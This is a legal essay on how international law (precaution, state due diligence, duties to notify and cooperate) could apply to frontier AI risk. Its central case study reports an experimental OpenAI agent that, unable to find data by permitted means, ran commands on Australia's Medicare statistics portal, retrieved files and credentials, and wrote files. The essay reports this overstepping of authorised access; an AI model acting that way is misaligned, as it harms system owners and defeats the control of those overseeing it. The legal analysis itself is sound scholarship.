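A government can object to outside scrutiny on the ground that how it regulates its AI companies is a purely domestic matter. The UN Charter gives this objection some support, because it does not authorise the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. But in 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, said that whether a matter is solely domestic depends on the development of international relations. States that recognised frontier AI risk as a common concern would be expressly agreeing that it is not solely domestic, so a government that had joined them could no longer tell the others that the risk did not concern them.

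The label would help most before any harm has occurred. If an AI agent emptied accounts at a Barbadian bank, Barbados could complain without it. Barbados would find it much harder to question the United States about a model that a company in California is still testing. The label would give it grounds to ask, but no right to inspect the laboratory or delay the release. The United States could object that the model is a domestic matter, but governments already mostly fail with that argument, since the General Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI without a vote. The label would remove what remains of the objection.

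Recognition could also affect how lawyers read treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a preamble is part of the context used to interpret a treaty's terms. A label in the preamble of an AI treaty would therefore favour broader readings of the treaty's vaguer articles. The label would be harder to use in interpreting older treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, obliges each party to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A lawyer could argue that these measures now include controls on AI models that can help design a pathogen, and could cite the label as evidence that states take the danger seriously. But the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider other rules that apply between the parties, and a phrase in a resolution is not a rule, so the other side could fairly give it little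 weight.

The label may add more to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not specifically address human extinction. A party might include frontier AI risk in its assessment because of the label, but it would still decide for itself what to ban.

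The best model for a new rule of customary law is the human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. The General Assembly recognised that right in 2022 by 161 votes to none, with 8 abstentions, and the Court treated the vote as evidence that states accept it. Papadaki's *In a general manner* quotes the International Law Commission's later view that the resolution helped the Court's reasoning "rather than serving as the source of the right". More than 100 states had also put the right into their constitutions or legislation. A resolution on frontier AI risk would carry similar weight only if a comparable body of national law supported it.

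Of the label's uses, opening negotiations depends least on its legal force, because a phrase can focus diplomats' attention even if no court would apply it. But the phrase can also distract them. The Commission took six years to restore the words "common concern of humankind" to one preamble, and states negotiating an AI framework could lose time in the same way. If a sponsor has to choose between the phrase and a duty to test models, it should give up the phrase.

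### The route that needs no label

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states have a duty to regulate AI even if they never recognise its risks as a common concern. Scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, and the three lawyers argue that the precautionary principle is meant for this kind of disagreement. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which states the principle for the environment, says that states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Treaties and trade rules have since applied similar thinking to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. The three therefore argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, that it covers dangerous technology, and that it obliges states to act.

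Druzin, Boute and Ramsden then connect precaution to the right to life, which they say binds states through both treaties and custom. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but a state must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those that private companies create. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental threats. The European Court of Human Rights is more specific, requiring states to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near people's homes, through rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. The three conclude that states owe people the same kind of protection from AI. This approach has a practical advantage because many human rights bodies can already hear complaints, whereas it might be hard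 to find another international tribunal with jurisdiction.

Lawyers disagree about whether precaution binds states as general law. A World Trade Organization panel left the question open in *EC–Biotech*, a dispute over Europe's approval of genetically modified products. Its 2006 report called the legal debate "still ongoing" and noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend" towards making it customary law. The 2025 climate opinion used precaution only as a guide to other rules and did not settle the matter. The three lawyers call precaution a general principle, but the panel's doubts covered that as well. The lawyers also acknowledge that one scholar, Arie Trouwborst, confines the principle to the environment.

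It is also unclear whether precaution requires a state to act or only permits it to. The Rio wording removes an excuse for delay but does not command states to regulate. James Crawford, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote that the principle could imply that regulation is *justified* while a risk remains uncertain. This weaker reading has solid support in trade law. World Trade Organization rulings allow a government to base health measures on the views of a respected scientific minority, so a state that restricted dangerous AI models would have some defence if a trading partner sued. A stronger version would make developers prove that their models are safe before release. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden find this logical but concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to read precaution as reversing the burden of proof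 in a 2010 case about pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay.

A middle position has better judicial support. In the 2025 climate opinion, the Court agreed that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". If the same standard applied to AI, a government would have to investigate credible warnings and respond to what it found, but it could choose how. "Plausible" is a lower threshold than Cottier's "likely", and the report of the UN's scientific panel would do much to meet it. Whatever its legal force, the label would serve as an admission, because a state that had accepted frontier AI risk as a common concern could hardly claim afterwards that it had seen no plausible sign of danger.

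Opponents of regulation reply that precaution has drawbacks. John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus that it poses an existential risk, and he cites Cass Sunstein, an influential critic of strong precaution, in support. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* gives the good answer that Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But Sunstein's view is about sensible policy and does not show what international law requires.

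The precedents on the right to life are also less helpful than they first appear. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* to show that a threat need not be imminent. In that case, the Human Rights Committee considered a danger to Torres Strait Islanders that was 10 to 15 years away, but it found no violation of the right to life, in part because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government accused of neglecting AI's extinction risk would probably argue that it also still had time to act.

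Human rights bodies disagree about whether these duties protect people abroad. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that they can, if a state effectively controls the activity that causes the harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden rely on this opinion and say that the principle clearly covers AI. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reasoned similarly in *Sacchi*, a 2021 climate case, although it dismissed the complaint on other grounds. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the claims against foreign governments in *Duarte Agostinho*, which young people in Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. The court worried that accepting those claims would turn the European Convention on Human Rights into a global climate treaty. In 2025 the International Court of Justice said it did not need to decide when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad,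 because the answer depends on each treaty. Hazhar Jamali, in *Caution and Silence*, reads this as leaving the question open. Jamali finds a firmer basis in the customary duty to prevent harm, which does not depend on control over the victims, but a state owes that duty to other states and not to individuals.

The dispute matters less than it seems for extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the residents of the state where the AI is developed, and that state must protect them in any case. It matters a great deal for the Barbadian bank's customers, or for patients in a foreign hospital that an AI agent has shut down.

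A more basic obstacle is that the leading AI states have mostly not accepted the jurisdiction of the bodies that hear such complaints. No human rights court has jurisdiction over the United States or China. The United States is a party to the covenant that the Human Rights Committee monitors, but it has not accepted individual complaints and has long denied that the covenant applies outside its territory. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. A complaint against a European government that failed to supervise a developer would have better prospects, but most frontier AI development happens outside Europe.

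The law on who may bring a claim, and who may act alone, is only partly settled. When one state's breach injures another, the injured state can demand that the breach stop and claim reparation. If the duty is *erga omnes*, any other state can also demand that the breach stop and seek reparation for the injured state, but not for itself. Papadaki points out that a court can hear either claim only with the consent of the states involved. Whether states owe duties about frontier AI risk to everyone is an open question, because the Court's reasoning on custom rested on shared spaces such as the atmosphere, and data centres are not shared spaces. A treaty that contained the label would make such duties much easier to argue for among its parties. Any state may respond on its own in ways that break none of its obligations, for instance by ending voluntary scientific cooperation. An injured state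 may also take proportionate countermeasures. Whether uninjured states may do so is disputed, and the International Law Commission deliberately left the point open in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Cottier's view that the label would give them a responsibility to act therefore goes well beyond settled law, and a state that cut off chip exports on that basis alone would be taking a considerable legal risk.

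## A state's duty to supervise private AI developers

Private companies build almost all frontier AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. A government that wants to hold another state responsible for harm from a model therefore has to explain how the company's conduct is connected to that state.

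### Whose act it is

The rules of attribution determine when an act counts as the act of a state. The International Law Commission set them out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and courts treat most of them as customary international law. The acts of a ministry, legislature, court, police force, province or city are acts of its state. A company's conduct counts only in unusual cases, such as when the company was using governmental powers given to it by law, or when the state directed or controlled the conduct or later adopted it as its own. The threshold for control is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts.

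By that measure, a government contract, tax break or state shareholding does not make a developer's conduct the state's own. The point about shareholdings matters for Chinese laboratories backed by public money. If an intelligence agency told a developer to use an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry's systems, the intrusion would be the state's own act, regardless of how well the state had supervised the company.

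A state can be responsible for what it failed to do. In 1918 a dismissed worker shot and killed the American superintendent of a mine in northern Mexico, and the local authorities let him escape. The United States brought a claim, known as *Janes*, and in 1925 a claims commission ordered Mexico to pay because it had failed to pursue the killer. The commission did not hold Mexico responsible for the killing itself.

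The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to polluting companies in its 2025 climate opinion. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the Court as saying that a state may be responsible for not taking "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* explains that the state's failure to regulate may itself be the wrongful act. The opinion contains little else about companies. A University of Auckland commentary suggests that this could strengthen the opinion by keeping attention on governments.

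A claim that a state breached its duty to supervise suits cases involving AI agents. The claimant has to show that the state should have controlled the activity and did not, but can leave open whether an agent's unplanned intrusion is legally the act of the company, an engineer or nobody.

### How courts built the duty

*Trail Smelter*, the oldest of the standard precedents, concerned a private smelter in British Columbia whose sulphur dioxide drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided the case is of serious consequence and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal then wrote operating rules for the smelter, which included recording instruments and emission limits that changed with the weather.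 The United States brought the claim, so it would find it awkward to argue today that a government is not answerable for a private plant.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. It said that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court would not presume knowledge merely because Albania controlled the waters, but it let Britain rely on inferences from the circumstances because a victim usually cannot collect evidence on another state's territory.

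The Court made the duty to supervise companies explicit in *Pulp Mills*, the 2010 dispute over a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina. It said due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. It added that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. Argentina showed that Uruguay had failed to notify it properly, but not that the mill had polluted the river.

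In 2001, the International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under these articles, a state should require prior authorisation for a hazardous activity, base its decision on an assessment of the risk to other countries, and monitor compliance. The articles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The second category seems to fit frontier AI well, although the drafters were thinking of dams and chemical plants.

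The closest precedent on private contractors is the 2011 opinion of the law of the sea tribunal's seabed chamber. Companies may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors them, and Nauru, a small island state that wanted to sponsor one, worried about having to pay for the company's accidents. The chamber answered that a sponsor must "do the utmost" to secure the company's compliance but does not guarantee it. This duty can become stricter as scientists learn more or as the activity becomes riskier. The sponsor also needs laws and administrative measures that it can enforce, since a contract with the company is not enough. A state that has done all this is not liable for damage the company causes anyway.

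In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice says that the diligence required of a state depends on the available science, relevant international standards and the state's own capabilities. States must regulate public and private operators, monitor them and enforce the rules.

These authorities can be combined into a single test. A claimant must show that significant harm was foreseeable, that the activity was within the state's jurisdiction or control, that the state knew or should have known of the danger, and that it had the capacity to act. The claimant must also show that the state failed to take adequate measures or failed to enforce them.

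### What happened to the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance, publishes statistics through this portal. Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that, during internal training and evaluation, it had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The underlying model was experimental, not meant for release, and did not have the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent had trouble finding the figures. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline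 based on documents released in parliament, adds that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public interface without a password. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server.

OpenAI told Services Australia by email on 10 September that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which could open other systems. But the company's 28 September statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

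In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologises. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, when it reviewed old training runs after the Hugging Face incident, and told Australia in September. That delay bears on a separate duty to share information.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the UN General Assembly, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports, and later called the company constructive. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes Australia's response as possible law enforcement action and new legislation from 2027. Australia has directed its response at the company and its own laws rather than at the US government, so the claim against the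 United States that follows is hypothetical.

### Whether the harm was foreseeable and significant

By June 2026 a state could have foreseen that an agent might break into a live system, because a model had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's small test network that April. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says that such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". The review was written with hindsight, and Australia would be the claimant, but the test results are independent of it. A diligent state would have asked developers to assess what an agent might do if it could not complete a task by permitted means.

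Significant harm is harder to establish. In the International Law Commission's commentary, "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. Services Australia had to investigate and repair its system, and stolen credentials can lead to worse harm. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese said the direct implications were minor, and according to the official review, the incident was important because of what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. American lawyers would quote both, and on the public facts, the harm probably was not significant.

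The label would not help this part of the claim. The specimen clause covers only severe harm, so an intrusion into a statistics portal falls even further short of the label's threshold than of the one in customary international law.

Australia would have a stronger complaint about the activity than about the damage. The duty is to prevent significant harm, and running capable agents on the open internet with reduced safeguards risked such harm. The same behaviour on a hospital's server might have shut down its wards. A complaint about the activity would concern a risk that the United States allowed to continue, so the harmless outcome would matter less.

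Most of the precedents concern physical harm. *Trail Smelter* was about fumes and *Pulp Mills* about effluent, and the International Law Commission's articles on prevention apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". An AI agent that copies files from a server causes no such harm. Some frontier AI harms would be physical, such as an epidemic from a pathogen that a model helped to design, and those could fit fairly easily within the articles. A claim over a purely digital intrusion would have to rely on *Corfu Channel*, which protects the rights of states in general.

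Governments have argued for a decade about whether *Corfu Channel* applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but made this a voluntary norm. France and Germany accept a binding duty. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice that would make due diligence a general obligation. Australia's published position is that a state that is aware of a wrongful cyber act from its territory, and able to stop it, *should* take reasonable steps to do so.

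Even among experts who accept the duty in cyberspace, most think it applies only once a state knows of a harmful operation. The *Tallinn Manual*, the best-known study of international law on cyber operations, records that most of its experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. Environmental law does require states to act in advance. This difference is crucial for frontier AI because an AI agent can finish an intrusion in an hour, before any government could learn of it.

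The label could help most here. If the United States joined a text that recognised frontier AI risk as a common concern, it would have accepted that the danger crosses borders and needs attention before anything goes wrong. That would be a reason to control the risk in advance, as with pollution. But the United States could sign the text and still repeat that it sees no binding duty.

### Jurisdiction, knowledge and capacity

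Jurisdiction is the easiest step for Australia. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and the United States can regulate how the company trains its models wherever the servers are. If the agent had run in a data centre in a third country, that country might have been responsible too. The Court's climate opinion, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, allows a claimant to invoke the responsibility of each state that shares in the same wrongful act. The case is harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run the model anywhere. The home state therefore has to exercise its diligence before publication.

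The US government probably did not know about the intrusion in June, because OpenAI itself did not notice it until August. A claim based on knowledge of the particular act, as in *Corfu Channel*, would therefore fail. A claim based on the general danger is stronger. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court said that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. If that approach extends to AI, the test results from April would support a claim against the United States.

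Sparke Helmore's legal guide *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* dates OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face incident to 21 July, so a state cannot be faulted for failing to act on it in June. After 21 July, no government could plausibly say that it had no warning. An expert quoted in SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* said the incident showed the "magnitude" of the threat.

A government cannot improve its legal position much by choosing not to monitor developers. According to Australia's review, developers have "the greatest visibility" of how their models behave, so a state that relies on them to volunteer information will often be ignorant. Diligence here means giving inspectors or a testing institute access to models before release and requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour. Because the label would acknowledge the danger, it would make ignorance a weaker excuse.

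The capacity step also favours Australia. The United States has the companies, much of the world's expertise, and a federal centre that already tests models by agreement with developers. Poorer states may owe less. Washington could object that government lawyers have struggled against technology companies, and *Silicon Sovereigns* describes them as "hopelessly outgunned". But a state that can tax and subpoena a company has the means to supervise it. The federal government could not blame its constitution either, since a state may not plead its internal law as an excuse. A good law in California would also count as an American measure.

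### What diligence would demand, and what the law now requires

The climate opinion could measure diligence against states' agreed goal of trying to hold warming to 1.5°C and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's findings on roughly what that requires. AI researchers have reached no comparable consensus, so a state accused of carelessness can reply that no one has established how much care is required.

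In *Pulp Mills*, the Court judged whether the Uruguayan mill used suitable technology by consulting a European Commission manual on the best available techniques for making pulp and paper. Uruguay was not in the European Union and had not agreed to the manual, but the judges used it because it described what competent operators in the industry did. A tribunal could similarly consult the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, or the safety frameworks that developers themselves publish. For the Medicare portal, it would have to decide whether a competent developer would let an experimental agent with reduced safeguards operate freely on the live internet.

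On that basis, a tribunal could look for several measures. The state would require a written risk assessment before a developer gives a powerful new model access to outside systems, even for training. People independent of the company would test the model for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The most dangerous models might need a licence, as nuclear plants do, although few governments have gone that far and a tribunal would hesitate to demand it. The developer would monitor its agents while they run and keep records that an inspector can read. An official would have the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law at NUS, summarises an op-ed in which Jon Truby, a legal scholar in Singapore, goes further. He cites due diligence and the prevention of transboundary harm in support of a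 UN-backed plan with crisis triggers and shutdown measures.

The main rules in the three largest jurisdictions differ widely on these measures.

| Measure | US federal law | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | No general duty | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk and publish their approach | Developers must assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable models | Security assessment before many public services launch |
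| Outside testing | Voluntary | No duty, but developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators | Officials may evaluate a model; the code of practice generally expects outside evaluators | Regulators test models during registration |
| Licence | None | None | None, but developers must notify the Commission | Registration works much like a licence for public services |
| Monitoring | No general duty | Developers must report critical safety incidents | Developers must track and report serious incidents | Providers must stop and report unlawful content |
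| Power to halt | No power specific to frontier models | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | Regulators can suspend a service |
| Models in internal use | No general rule | Partly covered | Largely outside the law until the model reaches the market | Outside the main rules |

The last row matters most for Australia because OpenAI never intended to release the model that entered the Medicare portal. The voluntary scheme in President Trump's executive order of June 2026 concerns access before release, so it would not have covered this model even if it had been in operation. China's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt research that a company does not offer to the public in China. The EU's AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, although the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed,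 also asks developers to consider risks during development.

California comes closest with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The Act requires large developers to consider catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It also penalises a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires a report on loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so the Medicare breach was probably not reportable, even if the model was large enough for the Act to apply. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

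These laws also tend to focus on domestic harm. The EU defines systemic risk by its impact on the European market, and the Chinese measures protect the public in China. A developer could comply with either and still endanger people in Barbados. States owe each other a duty to prevent transboundary harm, so a government that protects only its own residents has not met it. California's Act does not limit its definition of a catastrophe to harm suffered by Californians, which makes it better evidence of diligence than its modest penalties suggest.

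American lawyers could fairly argue that the United States did enough. Federal law makes it a crime to break into a computer, and it can apply to break-ins on foreign computers. California regulates the largest developers. When the agent entered the portal, hardly any country regulated models in internal use, so the United States was no worse than its peers. Even Australia's law had the same gap. Reporters asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not directly answer.

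The criminal law does not fill the gap, because it generally punishes people who intend an unauthorised intrusion, and OpenAI's staff did not intend this one. Information Age reports that Australia's review proposes an offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. The offence closely resembles the duty that international law imposes on states, and a home state that enacted such an offence would have good evidence of its own diligence.

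Australia could also point to how quickly OpenAI found remedies. After the breach, the company added network restrictions, monitoring and controls on live internet access, according to Gibson. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October about an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions. If a company can do this within weeks, a regulator could have demanded it earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat repairs after an accident as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage repairs. International tribunals have no such rule, although they might well be concerned about discouraging repairs too.

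### Weak laws and weak enforcement

Governments can easily do the minimum under a duty of conduct. A state can pass a short statute, appoint a small office and say that it has acted. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that states outside the European Union have been wary of regulating AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage, so they have a motive to do no more than this. That motive is the strongest reason to doubt that the duty would change much.

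The case law limits how weak the rules may be. Since the seabed chamber would not accept a contract as a substitute for legislation, voluntary testing agreements between the US government and American developers probably do not amount to diligence by themselves. But the chamber could also require sponsoring states to match the rules of the International Seabed Authority, which manages deep-seabed mining. AI has no equivalent body or minimum standard, so a tribunal would have to construct a standard from differing national laws. It would probably accept a modest law if the government applied it seriously.

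Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* recounts that, three weeks before the ICJ's 2025 opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights specified in more detail what states must require of companies, including through legislation that makes them investigate their own impact. The Inter-American opinion shows how a court could turn a loose standard into specific requirements for AI developers. It has little authority over the United States, which does not accept that court's jurisdiction.

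Enforcement may be easier to judge than legislation, because a tribunal can compare what a state did with that state's own rules. Once it learned of the Medicare breach, a diligent United States would have opened an inquiry, obtained OpenAI's records and checked the repairs. *Janes* suggests that failing to do so could be a separate breach of duty, though that case concerned a murder. The federal government's opposition to AI laws passed by US states could also hurt its defence. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, so the government would not be convincing if it relied on California's Act before an international tribunal.

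The label would add little to a state's duty to supervise private AI developers. The International Court of Justice called for a stringent standard of due diligence on climate change because the threat is grave, and frontier AI risk might warrant one for the same reason, whatever states call it. States that wanted stricter national laws would have to write the requirements into a treaty.

### Proving that better supervision would have helped

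Causation is simpler for an AI intrusion than for climate change in one respect. Climate damage comes from the combined emissions of many countries over many decades. According to Slaughter and May, the International Court of Justice said in 2025 that scientists can determine each state's total contribution, but Judge Georg Nolte cautioned in a declaration that science cannot determine the extent of a state's wrongdoing. The Medicare portal intrusion involved one agent and one server, and the company has admitted what happened.

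Australia would have difficulty proving that the US government's failure led to the intrusion. It would have to show that a better American law would have kept the agent out, even though OpenAI might have broken that law or overlooked the flaw. Under the 2007 genocide judgment, a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide if it fails to use the means available to it, even if those means might not have worked. To receive compensation, however, the claimant has to show with sufficient certainty that the state could have averted the harm. The seabed chamber likewise refused to presume that a sponsoring state's failure caused the damage. Australia could therefore establish a breach more easily than it could recover money.

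A claim against the United States would be harder to prove for misuse than for this accident. If a criminal had used a public model to enter the portal, the United States could argue that the criminal's choice caused the harm, and that he could have used another country's model. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI played a part, and the company controlled both the agent and its internet access. These facts are about as simple as lawyers could expect in a first test of the duty, although the damage was small.

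### What Australia could realistically claim

Australia's best claim would be that the United States failed to require an assessment of the risk to other countries. A state can breach that kind of duty without causing significant harm. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had built a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental impact. Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, and the Court declared Costa Rica in breach but awarded no compensation. A similar declaration about frontier AI would be a valuable precedent, since other states could use it before anything worse happened.

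Without the label, this claim is seriously weak because the duty to assess comes from environmental law and the United States denies that a general duty of due diligence exists. A General Assembly resolution containing the label would help Australia argue that the environmental rule fits AI, but on present law the argument would probably still fail. If a treaty contained the label and also required risk assessments, the claim would succeed because of the assessment requirement. Australia would in any case need American consent to bring the claim before the Court, since the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The claim is more useful in negotiations, where Australia could ask the United States to regulate models that developers use internally.

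A second breach would give Australia a much stronger case, even without the common-concern label. Australia's official review predicts that "more incidents are likely". If an American developer's agent shut down an Australian hospital in 2027 while US federal rules were still voluntary, the United States could no longer say that it had no warning or that the harm was minor, and it would have to defend what it had done since June 2026.

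## Duties to cooperate, notify and share information

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that cooperation on climate change is "not a matter of choice for States" but a legal obligation. A similar duty for frontier AI would let Australia complain that nobody told its government about the Medicare breach for almost twelve weeks, regardless of how much damage the agent did.

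### What the duty demands

Foster, in *The "Duty To Cooperate"*, calls the Court's recognition of this customary duty "a breakthrough moment". The duty mainly requires effort. In the text published by the United Nations, the Court says that states do not have to conclude a treaty, but must try in good faith to find some suitable form of collective action. Even after signing a treaty, states must consider whether their existing arrangements still work, because cooperation has to be "sustained and continuous". Each state has some discretion over how it cooperates, but it may not use that discretion as an excuse for doing nothing, or treat its contribution as voluntary and closed to other states' scrutiny.

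In 1957, an arbitral tribunal explained some of what "good faith" requires. France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees, which drains into Spain, and Spain said that France needed its consent. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain and give real weight to its interests, but that Spain had no veto. A state would breach good faith if it broke off talks without justification, caused abnormal delays or systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals. On that standard, the United States would have to listen to Barbados's objections to a dangerous model and answer them, but it could still allow the model's release.

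The duties to notify and consult are more concrete. The Court says that a state must notify and consult when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states concerned need to talk to work out how to prevent it. The states must also exchange information, and a tribunal can order them to do so. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal declined, but ordered the two governments to consult, share information about the plant's risks and monitor its effects on the sea.

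### Whether the duty covers AI now

The Court framed the customary duty to cooperate for the environment, and only one of its two main reasons for the duty carries over to AI. That reason is that uncoordinated efforts by individual states may achieve little, which is as true of frontier models as of emissions. The other reason, that all states share the climate system, does not carry over because states do not share a data centre in the same way.

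A Verfassungsblog commentary observes that in many earlier rulings the Court carefully weighed what states did and believed before declaring a rule of custom, whereas in 2025 it mostly clarified rules it took to exist already. The commentary welcomes this approach. But the approach makes it harder for a lawyer to extend the duty to AI, because the opinion contains little analysis of state practice to use as a model, and state practice on AI is only a few years old.

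A more general duty does apply to AI today. The UN Charter lists international cooperation among the UN's purposes, and the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations says that states must cooperate whatever their political systems. But neither text specifies what a state must disclose, to whom or by when. A government that attended every meeting on frontier AI risk would probably comply even if it disclosed nothing, though refusing all contact would be hard to defend.

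States also have narrower duties that cover some AI harms without mentioning AI. The International Health Regulations, which almost every state has accepted, apply to disease regardless of its origin, so a government would have to report an outbreak of a pathogen designed with an AI model's help. If an AI agent caused an accident at a nuclear plant, the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents would apply. *Corfu Channel*, the case about the mines in Albanian waters, supports a duty to warn of a known danger, so a government that knew an agent was loose in a foreign hospital's network would find it hard to justify not giving a warning. But the developer will usually know before the government, so this duty achieves little unless the developer must tell the government.

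Most of these rules require a state to warn the states that an activity is likely to affect. A laboratory test showing that a new model can break into well-defended networks does not endanger any particular state, so no state has an obvious claim under these rules to hear about it. Recognizing frontier AI risk as a common concern would give every state an argument for being told, though not a right. States would still have to agree on a procedure that sets a deadline, a contact point and a list of reportable events, as they have done several times for other dangers.

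### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles deal mainly with planned activities. If the risk assessment for a hazardous activity indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must give the countries likely to be affected timely notice, together with the assessment and the technical information behind it. Those countries have up to six months to respond, and the state should not authorise the activity in the meantime. If they object, the governments consult. If the consultations do not produce an agreement, the state may go ahead, but it must take the other countries' interests into account.

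A state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds for worry can ask for the same procedure. In an emergency, the state of origin must warn the others without delay and by the fastest means it has. It may withhold information that is vital to national security or would reveal industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can.

Nobody monitors compliance, because the articles are not a treaty. In *Pulp Mills*, a river treaty did contain a similar rule, but Uruguay authorised the mill before notifying Argentina through the two countries' joint commission. The Court found a breach of the treaty but would not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, and it treated its own finding as sufficient satisfaction for Argentina. A government that expects such a mild remedy may well start building before it notifies anyone.

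### The nuclear accident convention

On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States and China are both parties.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must do this "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and details such as the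 probable cause and the weather follow as they become known. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said that they would report them voluntarily.

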